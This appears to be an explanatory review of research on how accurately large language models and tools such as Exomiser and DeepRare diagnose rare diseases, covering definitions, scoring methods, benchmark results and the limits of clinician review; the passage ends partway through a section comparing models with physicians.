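# How accurately large language models diagnose rare diseases, and how far human review can be relied on

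## Rare diseases, how they are diagnosed, and how a model's answer is scored

A rare disease is one that affects fewer than about 1 in 2,000 people. Doctors know of more than 7,000, most of them genetic, and those outside specialist centres rarely see any given one. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn a description of a patient into a list of possible diagnoses. Researchers have measured how often the right disease comes first on that list, or appears on it at all. Their results range from fewer than one case in a hundred to about nine in ten, depending on the model and the cases. Some suggestions will be wrong, so developers and hospitals generally expect a clinician to check them, but trials have found that a wrong suggestion can mislead the clinician.

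### What counts as rare

The threshold of 1 in 2,000 comes from European Union drug law, which encourages companies to develop "orphan" medicines. A medicine can qualify if it treats a serious condition that affects no more than five people in 10,000. The United States set its threshold in 1983 at fewer than 200,000 people in the country, according to *Operational description of rare diseases* (2024). In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) convert that to 86 per 100,000 at the time, or roughly 1 in 1,160. Most rare diseases fall far below both thresholds, so the choice between them barely affects how many diseases count as rare, though it considerably changes the number of patients.

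Definitions of "ultra-rare" vary more. Official ones usually set the limit at 1 in 50,000 people or fewer, according to the review *Global insight into rare disease and orphan drug definitions* (2025). Diagnostic studies use lower cut-offs, such as fewer than 1 in 100,000 in *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and fewer than 1 in a million in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). From here on, "ultra-rare" means fewer than about 1 in 100,000 people, unless a study uses a different cut-off.

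The number of rare diseases depends on what counts as a single disease. Orphanet, the European reference database, listed 6,527 in July 2025, according to *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026). Orphanet defines diseases by their clinical picture. Other counts exceed 10,000, which Lucano and colleagues attribute to lists that mix diseases with their subtypes and genetic forms. For example, variants in any of at least 22 genes can cause Bardet-Biedl syndrome. Clinicians see one syndrome, but OMIM, the standard catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders, has a separate entry for each genetic form. The same ambiguity arises when deciding whether a model's answer is right.

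Orphanet classes 72.2% of its diseases as genetic, meaning that they have a known gene or clearly run in families. Other authors estimate nearer 80%. Lucano and colleagues put the number of people living with a rare disease at 329 to 624 million worldwide. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues, who left out rare cancers, infections and poisonings, estimated 263 to 446 million, or 3.5 to 5.9% of the population.

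The analysis also shows that patients are unevenly distributed across rare diseases. Of the 3,585 diseases with usable prevalence data, 84.5% affect fewer than one person in a million, and for 2,496 the evidence consists of reports of single cases. The 390 diseases with a prevalence of at least 1 in 100,000, about one in ten of the total, account for more than 98% of the patients. A tool that handled only those 390 diseases would cover nearly every patient in the analysis but miss most rare diseases. Its test score would depend heavily on which cases the testers had collected.

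### From first symptom to confirmed diagnosis

Diagnosis usually starts with a family doctor or paediatrician and a symptom that has more common explanations. When those don't fit, the doctor refers the patient to a specialist in whichever organ seems worst affected, and that specialist may refer the patient again. Orphanet classifies about two-thirds of rare diseases under more than one medical field, so each specialist may see only part of the pattern. The process takes four to eight years on average, according to figures that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

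A clinician who suspects a genetic cause can order sequencing. The most common form is exome sequencing, which reads the roughly 2% of the genome that codes for proteins, where about 85% of known disease-causing variants lie. *Phenotype-aware prioritisation of rare Mendelian disease variants* (Kelly, Szabo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the results are then narrowed down. A typical exome contains 60,000 to 100,000 variants in protein-coding regions, nearly all of them harmless or unrelated to the illness. Software discards those that are common in the general population. This can still leave tens to a few hundred candidates, and a team of clinicians and scientists then has to work out whether a fault in one of those genes would explain what they see in the patient. If they can link a variant to the findings, the patient has a confirmed molecular diagnosis. The sequence alone is rarely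 enough for a diagnosis, and a poor description of the patient can lead the team to miss the right variant even when it is in the data.

Genomic testing yields a diagnosis in fewer than half of cases, according to *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026). Orphanet has a code for patients who remain undiagnosed after a full investigation. Expert centres estimate that these patients may make up as many as half of all people with a rare disease.

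A language model could propose a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings), help choose a genetic test, or help sort the variants in the results. Research has concentrated on the differential diagnosis. Of the 15 studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, only two gave the model any genetic data.

### One patient, written two ways

Most of what doctors know about a patient sits in free text, meaning letters and clinic notes in ordinary sentences. Here is a short note on an invented patient:

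> A nine-year-old girl comes to the eye clinic. Her sight began to blur about a year ago, and new glasses have not helped. The lenses inside both eyes sit too high. She is much taller than her classmates, with long, thin fingers and a sideways curve of the spine. A heart scan shows an aorta of normal width. She does well at school. Her father, also very tall, died suddenly at 38.

Diagnostic software mostly needs clinical findings recorded as phenotype terms. Each term is a standard label for one finding, taken from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of more than 15,000 terms. The HPO defines "Ocular hypertension", for instance, as a pressure inside the eye at least two standard deviations above the population mean. The terms form a hierarchy, with broad terms such as "Abnormality of the nervous system" above narrower ones. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu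 and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project that maintains the vocabulary has also compiled a profile of typical findings for each of more than 8,100 rare diseases.

A phenopacket is a structured file that holds one patient's case in this form. Ladewig, Jacobsen and colleagues (2022), in *GA4GH Phenopackets*, work through a real example, an infant with a tumour of the retina, down to eye pressures and tumour genetics. A bare version for the girl above would look like this:

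| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | patient-1 |
| Sex | Female |
| Age at last examination | P9Y (nine years) |
| Findings observed | Ectopia lentis (onset P8Y); Tall stature; Arachnodactyly; Scoliosis |
| Findings excluded | Aortic root aneurysm; Intellectual disability |
| Diagnosis | Marfan syndrome |

"Ectopia lentis" means a displaced lens, and "arachnodactyly" means long, thin fingers. In a real file, each term also has its HPO code. The excluded findings matter too. Homocystinuria, a metabolic disorder, can also cause displaced lenses and a tall, thin build, but it often causes intellectual disability, which this girl does not have.

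This record leaves out the father's death and the direction in which the lenses moved. The direction is a clue because Marfan syndrome tends to displace the lenses upwards and homocystinuria downwards. The format can hold more detail, but someone has to enter it, and published cases vary a lot in how much they include. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,213 phenopackets, of which 1,805 recorded fewer than five observed findings. Those files came from Phenopacket Store, a public collection that curators build from published case reports. *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets* (Danis, Bamshad and colleagues, 2025) describes a release with 6,668 cases of 475 genetic diseases, and later releases are larger. Many of the accuracy figures for language models on rare diseases are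 based on this collection.

### How Exomiser and a language model each produce a list

Exomiser is a program that ranks genetic diagnoses and is widely used, including by the UK's Genomic Medicine Service. It is not a language model. It measures how closely the patient's phenotype terms resemble the findings on record for each gene and its diseases, and gives partial credit for inexact matches. For example, if the patient has arachnodactyly and a disease profile lists only a broader finger abnormality, the disease earns some credit because the two terms are close in the hierarchy. The program also uses findings in mice and zebrafish with faults in the equivalent gene, and where a gene has no such data, it can use evidence from genes whose proteins interact with it. *Phenotype-driven strategies for exome prioritization of human Mendelian disease genes* (Smedley and Robinson, 2015) describes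 the original version, which gives each gene a phenotype score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

When given DNA data, Exomiser first filters the patient's variants by how common they are, how they affect the gene and whether they fit the expected pattern of inheritance. It then gives each remaining variant a score, which is higher for rare variants with a harmful predicted effect, and combines it with the phenotype score for that gene. In one benchmark on real patients that Kelly and colleagues cite, adding phenotype terms raised the share of cases with the correct variant in first place from 3% to 74%. Exomiser can also run on phenotype terms alone, which is how Reese and colleagues compared it with language models. Either way, the candidates come from a fixed database and have standard codes attached.

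A language model instead generates text a piece at a time, following patterns learned from an enormous body of writing that can include textbooks and case reports. It has no table of disease profiles to search unless someone connects it to one. When asked for a differential diagnosis, it writes disease names in order, and that order is the ranking, even if no score was calculated for each name. Jiang and colleagues asked their models to state a confidence for each of five diseases, and the models generated those figures as text, just as they did the names.

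Reese and colleagues wrote software that turns a phenopacket into a short description for a model to read. The description gives the patient's sex and ages, lists the findings doctors observed and those they excluded, and leaves out the diagnosis. A model can also read the clinic note directly, which is a large part of its practical appeal because coding findings into phenotype terms by hand is slow.

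Three kinds of language model come up repeatedly in the research. GPT-4-class models, from 2023 and 2024, answer straight away. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or DeepSeek-R1, work through a problem at length before they answer. Agentic systems use a language model to direct searches and other tools. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, DeepRare. It accepts free text, phenotype terms, raw genetic data or a mixture, looks up literature and similar cases, and drafts hypotheses. It then searches again for evidence for or against each one. If it rejects them all, it goes back to collect more evidence. Finally, it returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses with references.

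### Scoring the list

Scoring a list of diagnoses requires deciding whether any name on it is the right disease. Exomiser's codes make this fairly easy, but a language model may use an old synonym or name the family of diseases without the subtype. Reese and colleagues used a computer to match the names to Mondo, a catalogue that merges disease names from several sources, and succeeded for 94% of them. They also accepted slightly more general answers, such as "geleophysic dysplasia" for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2. This seems fair when the model wasn't given the DNA data that separates the subtypes. Zhao and colleagues instead had another language model, GPT-4o, find the position of the correct diagnosis in each list.

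The usual measure is then top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k on the list. Papers also call it Recall@k or Hit@k. Suppose a model returns ten diseases for each of five patients:

| Case | Rank of the right diagnosis | In top 1 | In top 5 | In top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
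| D | 8 | No | No | Yes |
| E | Absent | No | No | No |
| **Accuracy** | | **2 of 5 = 40%** | **3 of 5 = 60%** | **4 of 5 = 80%** |

The same ten-item lists score 40% or 80% depending on k, so comparing two accuracy figures is of little use unless both use the same k. Top-1 accuracy is the relevant figure if people are likely to act on the first suggestion. Top-10 accuracy matters more if a specialist will read the whole list, although the specialist must then rule out at least nine wrong diseases, or all ten in case E.

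Whatever k is chosen, these collections contain only solved cases, because testers need to know the answer to score a case. They leave out the many patients who remain undiagnosed after full investigation, who arguably need help most.

### Checking the answer

In human review, also called human-in-the-loop review, a clinician checks a model's suggestion before anyone acts on it. Its main known risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, even when it is wrong.

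Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A model that gives 100 diagnoses 80% confidence each is well calibrated at that level if 80 of them are correct, and badly overconfident if only 30 are. This matters for human review because one way to save clinicians' time, studied by Jiang and colleagues, is to accept the model's first suggestion when its confidence is high and send the other cases to a person. That works only if the stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

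Researchers disagree about how accurately language models diagnose rare diseases. Some hold that the models are not yet good enough and still do worse than older tools such as Exomiser, while others hold that the best systems already match or beat specialists. Researchers also disagree about human review. Some think the models' errors are tolerable as long as an expert checks each suggestion, while others think the check is itself a source of error, because a wrong suggestion can lead the expert to make the same mistake.

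## The view that language models are not yet accurate enough on rare diseases

Sceptics cite large tests in which language models ranked the wrong disease first for most patients, and one in which Exomiser, a much older program, did better with the same information. They also point out that models do best on tidy, textbook-like descriptions and worst on patients who have already seen many doctors. Nearly all of this evidence concerns GPT-4-class models and two early reasoning models from OpenAI. Those models have since been superseded, so their scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of current ones, but current models may still share some of their weaknesses.

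### Exomiser did better on the same cases

Reese and colleagues found 36 earlier studies of language models on differential diagnosis. Half had 78 cases or fewer, and in 34 of the 36 a person, usually a doctor, judged whether each answer was right. That judgement is often hard. In one published case, a pregnant woman had a heart attack that probably came from a tear in a coronary artery. GPT-4 suggested peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakness of the heart muscle around childbirth. This is a different disease, but a lenient marker might give the answer some credit because it is also a heart complication of pregnancy. In one earlier study of 80 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two markers agreed on only 66% of scores.

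Reese and colleagues therefore used far more cases and had software do the marking. Their 5,213 patients came from 726 publications and had 378 different genetic diseases, with an average of 16 phenotype terms each. Seven language models received each case as a short text, and Exomiser received the same phenotype terms without any DNA data. These are the results for Exomiser, the best general model, the best of three medical models, and the worst model:

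| Tool | Right diagnosis first | In top 3 | In top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, phenotype terms only | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| Medfound-176B | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.25% |

Exomiser ranked the correct disease first for about 620 more patients than o1-preview did. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap, since a McNemar test, which looks at the cases that only one of two methods got right, gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁵ for every model against Exomiser. The gap was wider further down the list. For nearly two in three patients, o1-preview's top ten did not contain the right disease, so a specialist who checked every suggestion would still have missed it. Exomiser also led among patients with heart, immune or neurological findings, and whether patients had few findings or many.

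Reese and colleagues plot the result for GPT-4o, the most widely studied model of its generation, without stating the figure. They report that every general model beat Meditron3-70B and none beat o1-preview, which means GPT-4o put the right diagnosis first in between 19% and 23.6% of cases. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) ran the same version of GPT-4o on 4,917 cases from a later release of the same collection. It put the right diagnosis first in 19.9% of them, in the top three in 27.0% and in the top ten in 31.2%. They also translated the cases into nine other languages, and first-place accuracy stayed between 16.9% and 20.6%. If the two sets of cases are about equally hard, o1-preview scored around four percentage points higher than GPT-4o, a gain one third the size of the remaining gap between o1-preview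 and Exomiser.

The marking software is unlikely to explain the result. It could not match 6% of the disease names, some of which may have been correct, but Exomiser led by 12 percentage points for ranking the right diagnosis first and by 22 for including it in the top ten. The software was also lenient over disease subtypes, but this applied to Exomiser's answers too.

The comparison leaves out what Exomiser does best, because laboratories normally run it with DNA data. With DNA data from 4,877 patients in the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme, Exomiser ranked the right gene first in 82.6% of cases and in the top ten in 93.6%. These were not the patients in the comparison, and all of them had a confirmed molecular diagnosis. Reese and colleagues also did not test any language model with DNA data. Still, a sceptic can fairly ask why a hospital that already has a patient's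 sequence would start with a language model.

In other respects the test suited Exomiser, which normally takes phenotype terms as input, whereas a language model can use a full clinical story. The collection does not keep the original descriptions, and many of its cases came from tables in papers, so the models mostly read lists of findings. The authors acknowledge this, and also that some of the records may be incomplete or inaccurate. Most of the authors belong to the Monarch Initiative, the research consortium that produces Exomiser, and some also help to maintain the HPO and the collection of test cases. None of this makes the results wrong, but a comparison run by people with no stake in either tool would be more convincing.

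Defenders of language models can also reply that Exomiser's lead depends on someone coding the findings first. In 2024, at least, GPT-4 could not reliably do this coding. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RareBench*, asked it to extract phenotype terms from 87 hospital records that doctors had already coded. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses terms or adds wrong ones, was 24.5%. GPT-4 was fairly good at spotting the relevant phrases (64.9%) but poor at converting such phrases into the standard terms (38.7%). A hospital that wanted Exomiser's accuracy would still have needed people to do or check the coding.

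A further limit is that Reese and colleagues did not train any model for the task or tune their prompts to improve accuracy. *RareBench* gives an idea of how much the prompt can matter. For six models weaker than GPT-4, the researchers added to each prompt the three solved cases with findings most like the new patient's. First-place accuracy rose by 108% on average, compared with 23% when the three cases were random. Some of the gain may have come from examples with the same disease as the patient, since the collection held about five cases per disease. Adding similar cases would help much less with a disease that nobody had recorded before.

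### Asking for the gene

Early results were worse when researchers asked for the faulty gene instead of the disease. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested several models on 276 published cases. GPT-4 did best, but its top ten included the right gene in only about one case in eight. Reese and colleagues, who discuss the study, give figures between 11.7% and 13.9% and consider naming the gene harder than naming the disease. Variants in one gene, *LMNA*, can cause 11 different diseases, and variants in many different genes can cause a single syndrome, such as Bardet-Biedl. Language models also often get gene symbols wrong, which matters less when the answer is a disease name.

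Some evidence favors the models. *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* reports that they improved on Exomiser's methods when ranking a supplied set of genes. This task is easier than naming a gene unprompted, but it is also closer to what a laboratory does once sequencing has produced a shortlist. However, for one of the two databases used in the comparison, each "patient" was the HPO's standard profile of a disease. Real patients seldom show every typical finding, and they usually have some findings with another cause.

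### Lower scores on messier cases

Models seem to do much better when the description is tidy. In another 2024 study, which Reese and colleagues discuss, Flaharty and colleagues described 63 genetic conditions using two to five characteristic findings for each. Models had the right condition in their top ten 81 to 89% of the time, more than twice o1-preview's rate on the 5,213 published patients. Sceptics see the higher figure as a test of whether a model can match textbook descriptions to diseases, which few people now doubt. It is harder to recognise a disease in someone who has only half of its typical features.

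The main diagnostic test in *RareBench* falls in between. It covered 2,185 patients with 421 rare diseases, about half from public collections and half from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. GPT-4 put the right disease first in 32.3% of cases and in its top ten in 58.9%. The other ten models put it first in 5.0% to 21.1% of cases. A separate task narrowed the choice to 77 diseases and gave the models full hospital records. GPT-4's first answer was still wrong more than half the time, although most of those patients had common diseases that resembled rare ones.

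Doctors in the same study also diagnosed some of the patients, and their results are one of the better arguments against the sceptics. Chen and colleagues chose 75 cases covering 16 diseases and recruited 50 specialists from 23 leading Chinese hospitals, with four specialists diagnosing each case. Working from the record alone, the doctors put the right disease first in 40.7% of cases. With books and web searches they reached 44.7%, and GPT-4, given the same text, reached 45.3%. GPT-4 had the right disease in its top ten in 80.0% of cases, against 52.4% for the doctors, but the doctors had probably written short lists, since their scores barely rose after their third suggestion. Sixteen diseases is a narrow sample, but these figures make it hard to argue that GPT-4 was unusually bad at this, because the specialists' first answers were also wrong more often than right.

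Hospital records pose a different difficulty because they contain so many findings. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records. Software searched the notes for rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results. The study kept a case only if at least three of the students agreed, which left 145 patients with 192 rare disease diagnoses. The software then extracted an average of 128 findings per patient from the discharge summaries, eight times as many as in the cases that Reese and colleagues used.

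Five open models were asked to list the ten most likely rare diseases from these findings. Llama 3.3 70B did best, correctly ranking 20.3% of the 192 diseases first and 40.1% in its top ten. Counted by patient, the figures were 19.3% and 35.2%. Mixtral did worst, correctly ranking 6.8% of the diseases first. A version of Llama 3 with extra biomedical training did worse than the general-purpose version. Similarly, the medical models did worse than the general ones in the Exomiser comparison.

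Eiz AlDin and colleagues think the models failed mostly at ranking the possible diagnoses. Nearly every patient had at least one finding that Orphanet lists for their disease, so the models had some of the relevant information. This is weak evidence, because one finding can be compatible with more than 1,000 rare diseases. More usefully, they observed that the models tended to succeed when many of the patient's findings matched the disease's typical presentation, and to fail when the presentation was ambiguous.

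This was also an odd diagnostic task. A discharge summary covers everything that happened in hospital, and the rare disease may have had little to do with why the patient was there. Many of the 128 findings could belong to other illnesses or to the treatment. A doctor would normally pick out the few that need explaining before drawing up a differential diagnosis, but these models were given the whole list. The low scores are a reason for caution about running a model over entire hospital records, but they don't measure how well the same model would do with a specialist's referral letter.

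### Weakest when help matters most

The models also do much better late in an investigation than early on. In *RareArena*, Chen and colleagues used an automated process to build two sets of cases from published reports. The first stopped before the tests that confirmed the diagnosis, and contained 49,760 cases of 4,597 rare diseases. The second included the full information, and had 22,901 cases of 3,522 diseases. Two physicians examined the data for several faults, including text that gave the answer away. Of the ten models tested, GPT-4o did best on both:

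| Information given to GPT-4o | Right diagnosis first | In top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings before confirmatory tests | 33.1% | 56.9% |
| Complete information | 64.2% | 85.9% |

The two sets differ in size and in the diseases they cover, so the 31-point gap in first-place accuracy is only a rough measure of what the tests added. The gap is still large enough to give sceptics a strong practical argument. Patients often wait years because nobody thinks of the right disease and orders the test for it. GPT-4o was more accurate once the test results were available, when doctors have much less need of a suggestion. Its accuracy also varied by type of disease. In systemic and rheumatological diseases, its best group, GPT-4o reached 48.5% even without the confirmatory tests, and it did better on inherited diseases than on others.

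GPT-4o scored lowest on patients whom other doctors had already failed to diagnose. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme supported by the National Institutes of Health, takes on such patients. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) collected 90 cases that the network's Vanderbilt site had eventually solved. Symptoms had typically begun in infancy, and the median time to the end of the evaluation was 7.6 years. Rizwan Hamid, the study's corresponding author, told Vanderbilt University Medical Center's news service that the wait sometimes exceeds ten years.

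The researchers gave each model the summary that the network prepares when it takes on a patient, which covers medical history, family history and earlier investigations. They asked for one ranked list of genetic diagnoses and another of non-genetic ones. Two doctors scored the lists without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. An answer counted as correct if the exact diagnosis appeared anywhere on the lists, which is more lenient than requiring it to be ranked first.

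GPT-4o listed the right diagnosis in 12 of the 90 cases (13.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.8 to 21.9%). Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own equipment, did so in nine (10.0%). Counting answers with the right condition but the wrong genetic subtype raises the figures to 23.3% for GPT-4o and 16.7% for Llama.

Clinical review by the network's own physicians had identified the diagnosis in only five of these cases (5.6%). The models' accuracy was therefore very low, but higher than the physicians'. All 90 patients were eventually diagnosed, so the 5.6% measures the review alone, not the network's full investigation. GPT-4o's lead over the physicians was statistically significant, but Llama's was not. However, the test treated 5.6% as an exact benchmark, although that figure rests on only five diagnoses, and GPT-4o identified only seven more than the physicians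 did.

Shyr and colleagues list three limits: the models worked from summaries instead of full records, the scoring involved some judgement, and the study used past cases. They conclude that GPT-4o could help clinicians by drafting an initial list of diagnoses, which takes about five seconds and costs about three cents per patient. Sceptics would point out that someone has to investigate those suggestions, and that for most patients in the study all of them were wrong.

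### How much newer models change

The most obvious reply to all of this is that the models have improved. None of these studies tested o3, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5. Only Reese and colleagues tested any of OpenAI's reasoning models, and only *MIMIC-RD* included a later reasoning model, the open Qwen 3 32B:

| Study | Models tested | Notable models not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, *RareBench* | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) and ten weaker models | GPT-4o, o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 |
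| Chen and colleagues, *RareArena* | GPT-4o and nine open models | o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 |
| Shyr and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B | o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 |
| Chimirri and colleagues | GPT-4o, Meditron3-70B | o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 |
| Reese and colleagues | o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, three medical models | Full o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 |
| Eiz AlDin and colleagues | Five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B | DeepSeek-R1 and all closed models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 |

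Publication dates can make results look newer than they are. The comparison with Exomiser appeared in a journal in February 2026, and its conclusion describes the models as the current best in class. But Reese and colleagues had posted a version under the same title in November 2024, and o1-preview dates from September of that year. *MIMIC-RD*, which also came out in 2026, refers in its abstract to "current state-of-the-art LLMs" but tested none of the leading commercial models.

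More recent scores are higher. *RareLens* (2026) reports that GPT-5 ranked the correct disease first in 57.1% of 8,567 cases, using only what was known at the first visit. GPT-4o did so in 33.1% of the early-stage cases in *RareArena*. Because the cases differed, the model can't be credited with the whole 24-point gap, but easier cases alone are unlikely to explain it. Defenders of the models can also point to agentic systems such as DeepRare, which can look things up before answering, as a reason to treat the older results as out of date.

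Sceptics can accept most of this and still be partly right. Diagnosis is still less accurate with early information than with later information, though the gap has narrowed. The diagnostic system in *RareLens*, which beat GPT-5, had the right disease in its top five for 79.6% of cases at the first visit and 96.1% at follow-up. GPT-5's first answer was still wrong for more than four patients in ten. A higher score on one collection of cases also does not show how a model would do on patients like the 90 at Vanderbilt, on whom GPT-4o did far worse than on published case reports.

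It also does not show that a newer model would beat Exomiser. To match Exomiser on the 5,213 cases, a newer model would have to rank the correct diagnosis first 12 percentage points more often than o1-preview did, and in the top ten 22 points more often. Exomiser can also analyse DNA, which it did not do in this comparison. Reese and colleagues have published all their prompts and the models' answers, so anyone with access to a current model can run the comparison again.

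## The view that models already match or beat specialists

Those who think language models are good enough for rare diseases rely mostly on systems from 2025 and 2026. Some search the literature before answering, and others have had extra training on rare cases. The best of them rank the right disease first for more than half of patients. The strongest direct evidence for this view is that one of them, DeepRare, outscored five experienced rare-disease physicians on 163 hospital cases. Most other studies that report a win over doctors compared models with generalists, or with a specialist working largely outside their own field, so they are weaker evidence about how models compare with experts.

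### How DeepRare reaches a diagnosis

Zhao and colleagues published DeepRare in *Nature* in February 2026. Its central component is a general language model, the host, which chooses each next step and records everything the system finds. The default host is DeepSeek-V3, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The host passes most of the routine work to six specialised programs called agent servers.

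Suppose a doctor enters the note about the nine-year-old girl with displaced lenses. DeepRare would work through it roughly as follows:

1. A language model picks out the clinical findings in the note. A matching program then converts each one to the closest phenotype term, and drops any finding that has no close match. "The lenses inside both eyes sit too high" should become "Ectopia lentis".
2. A search agent looks for pages about these findings on the web, in PubMed (the main index of medical papers) and in reference works such as Orphanet and OMIM. A smaller language model summarises each page and throws out any that are not medical.
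3. A second search agent compares the girl with a bank of 67,795 past cases. It retrieves the 50 with the most similar findings, ranks them again with a more precise method, and keeps those that seem relevant.
4. Two older diagnostic programs, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, each suggest five diseases. A language model adds five of its own without looking anything up.
5. The host reads all this material and drafts a list of possible diseases, which for this girl might include Marfan syndrome and homocystinuria.
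6. If the doctor has supplied sequencing data, Exomiser ranks the girl's variants, and the host revises its list to take account of the leading genes.
7. The host then tests each disease on the list. It searches for the disease by name, compares what it finds with the patient, and discards the disease if the two do not fit. If no disease survives, the system returns to the start, retrieves more material and tries again.
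8. For each surviving disease, the host writes an explanation with links to its sources, and a final check removes dead links.

The host also receives the original note, if there is one, when it makes and checks its list, so its input would still include the father's death and the direction in which the girl's lenses were displaced.

How a model is used seems to matter more than which model is used. On five public collections of cases, GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first 26.1% of the time when it answered alone, and 54.7% of the time as the central model in DeepRare. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 27.0% to 56.9%. Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from GPT-4o and similar models answering without references, so defenders can argue that it greatly understates how well the same models can diagnose with access to them.

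### Results against other tools

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on nine collections of cases covering 2,919 diseases. LabMedica's news report on the study, *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection*, puts the number of cases at 6,401. Using phenotype terms alone, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 57.18% of cases, averaged across the collections. The next best method, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, reached 33.39%.

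DeepRare's accuracy varied widely around the average. It scored 78% on a set of 40 cases from research papers, but 29% on 1,875 cases from MIMIC-IV, the American hospital database on which the models in *MIMIC-RD* also did poorly. It did best on kidney and urinary diseases (66%) and relatively badly on lung diseases (31%). Looking things up clearly helps, but diagnosing from messy hospital records is still difficult.

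Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with Exomiser as it is normally used, with exome data, on 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 69.1% of cases and Exomiser in 55.9%, a difference of about 22 patients. Among 162 patients at a children's hospital in Hunan, the difference was smaller, 63.6% to 58.0%, or about nine patients. Without the exome data, DeepRare's accuracy was only 39.9% in Shanghai and 33.3% in Hunan.

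DeepRare uses Exomiser's ranking as one of its inputs, so these results are evidence that a language model can improve on Exomiser's list, and they are no reason for a laboratory to stop running Exomiser. The size of the improvement is uncertain. A laboratory already getting results close to the 82.6% that Exomiser achieved in the 100,000 Genomes Project has less room to gain, although that figure was for finding the gene, and in different patients.

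### Results against five specialists

The comparison with doctors also used patients from Xinhua Hospital. The five physicians each had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases. They could use search engines and reference works but not AI, and could list up to five diagnoses per case.

| | Right diagnosis first | In top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRare | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Five physicians, average | 54.6% | 65.6% |

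DeepRare's lead for the first diagnosis is about 16 patients out of 163. Sampling error on its score is roughly seven percentage points either way, so the lead is probably real but could be small. The top-five comparison is less fair, because the physicians could give fewer than five diagnoses when they felt confident. Their figure is also an average, so the best of the five physicians may have come closer to DeepRare or even beaten it.

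DeepRare and the physicians saw only the same phenotype terms, which software had extracted from outpatient notes. This probably put the physicians at a greater disadvantage, because a specialist would normally read the notes, examine the patient and ask questions, and much of a specialist's skill lies in knowing which questions to ask. The result shows that DeepRare is better at interpreting a list of findings, but not whether it would beat the same physicians in their own clinics.

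The researchers started with 200 cases and dropped 37 because the physicians thought the notes contained too little information. Removing them probably raised both scores, so neither is a good estimate of accuracy on ordinary outpatients. DeepRare may also have benefited from having 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital, Xinhua, in its bank of past cases. A hospital without such an archive might get worse results.

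DeepRare's wrong answers were often close to the right one. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from its top five. In 38.5% of them, DeepRare had named a look-alike that phenotype terms could not distinguish from the true disease, such as Cornelia de Lange syndrome in place of CTCF-related disorder. In another 15.5%, it had named a related condition. Defenders can reasonably argue that such answers would still send the patient to the right clinic, where a genetic test might identify the disease. The largest group of errors (41.0%) is harder to defend, because DeepRare gave too much weight to vague findings and too little to specific ones. In some cases, for example, it emphasized a positive antinuclear antibody test, which is common to many conditions, and neglected a very low alkaline phosphatase, which is far more specific.

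Ten physicians checked the references DeepRare supplied for 180 cases and judged 95.4% of them to be reliable and relevant to its diagnosis. Some of the faulty references were web addresses the system had made up. This is a good result for anyone who has to check the system's work, but it is weak evidence that the diagnoses are correct, because a reliable reference can describe a disease the patient does not have.

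### Who the other doctors were

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*, report a much wider gap. They took 152 published Chinese cases of 66 rare diseases and removed genetic results, biopsies and other findings that would reveal the diagnosis. Four models each listed five possible diagnoses per case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the right one in 78.9% of cases, Gemini Advanced in 67.8%, GPT-4o in 63.2% and Llama 3.1 405B in 57.2%. The figure for "human physicians" was 26.3%.

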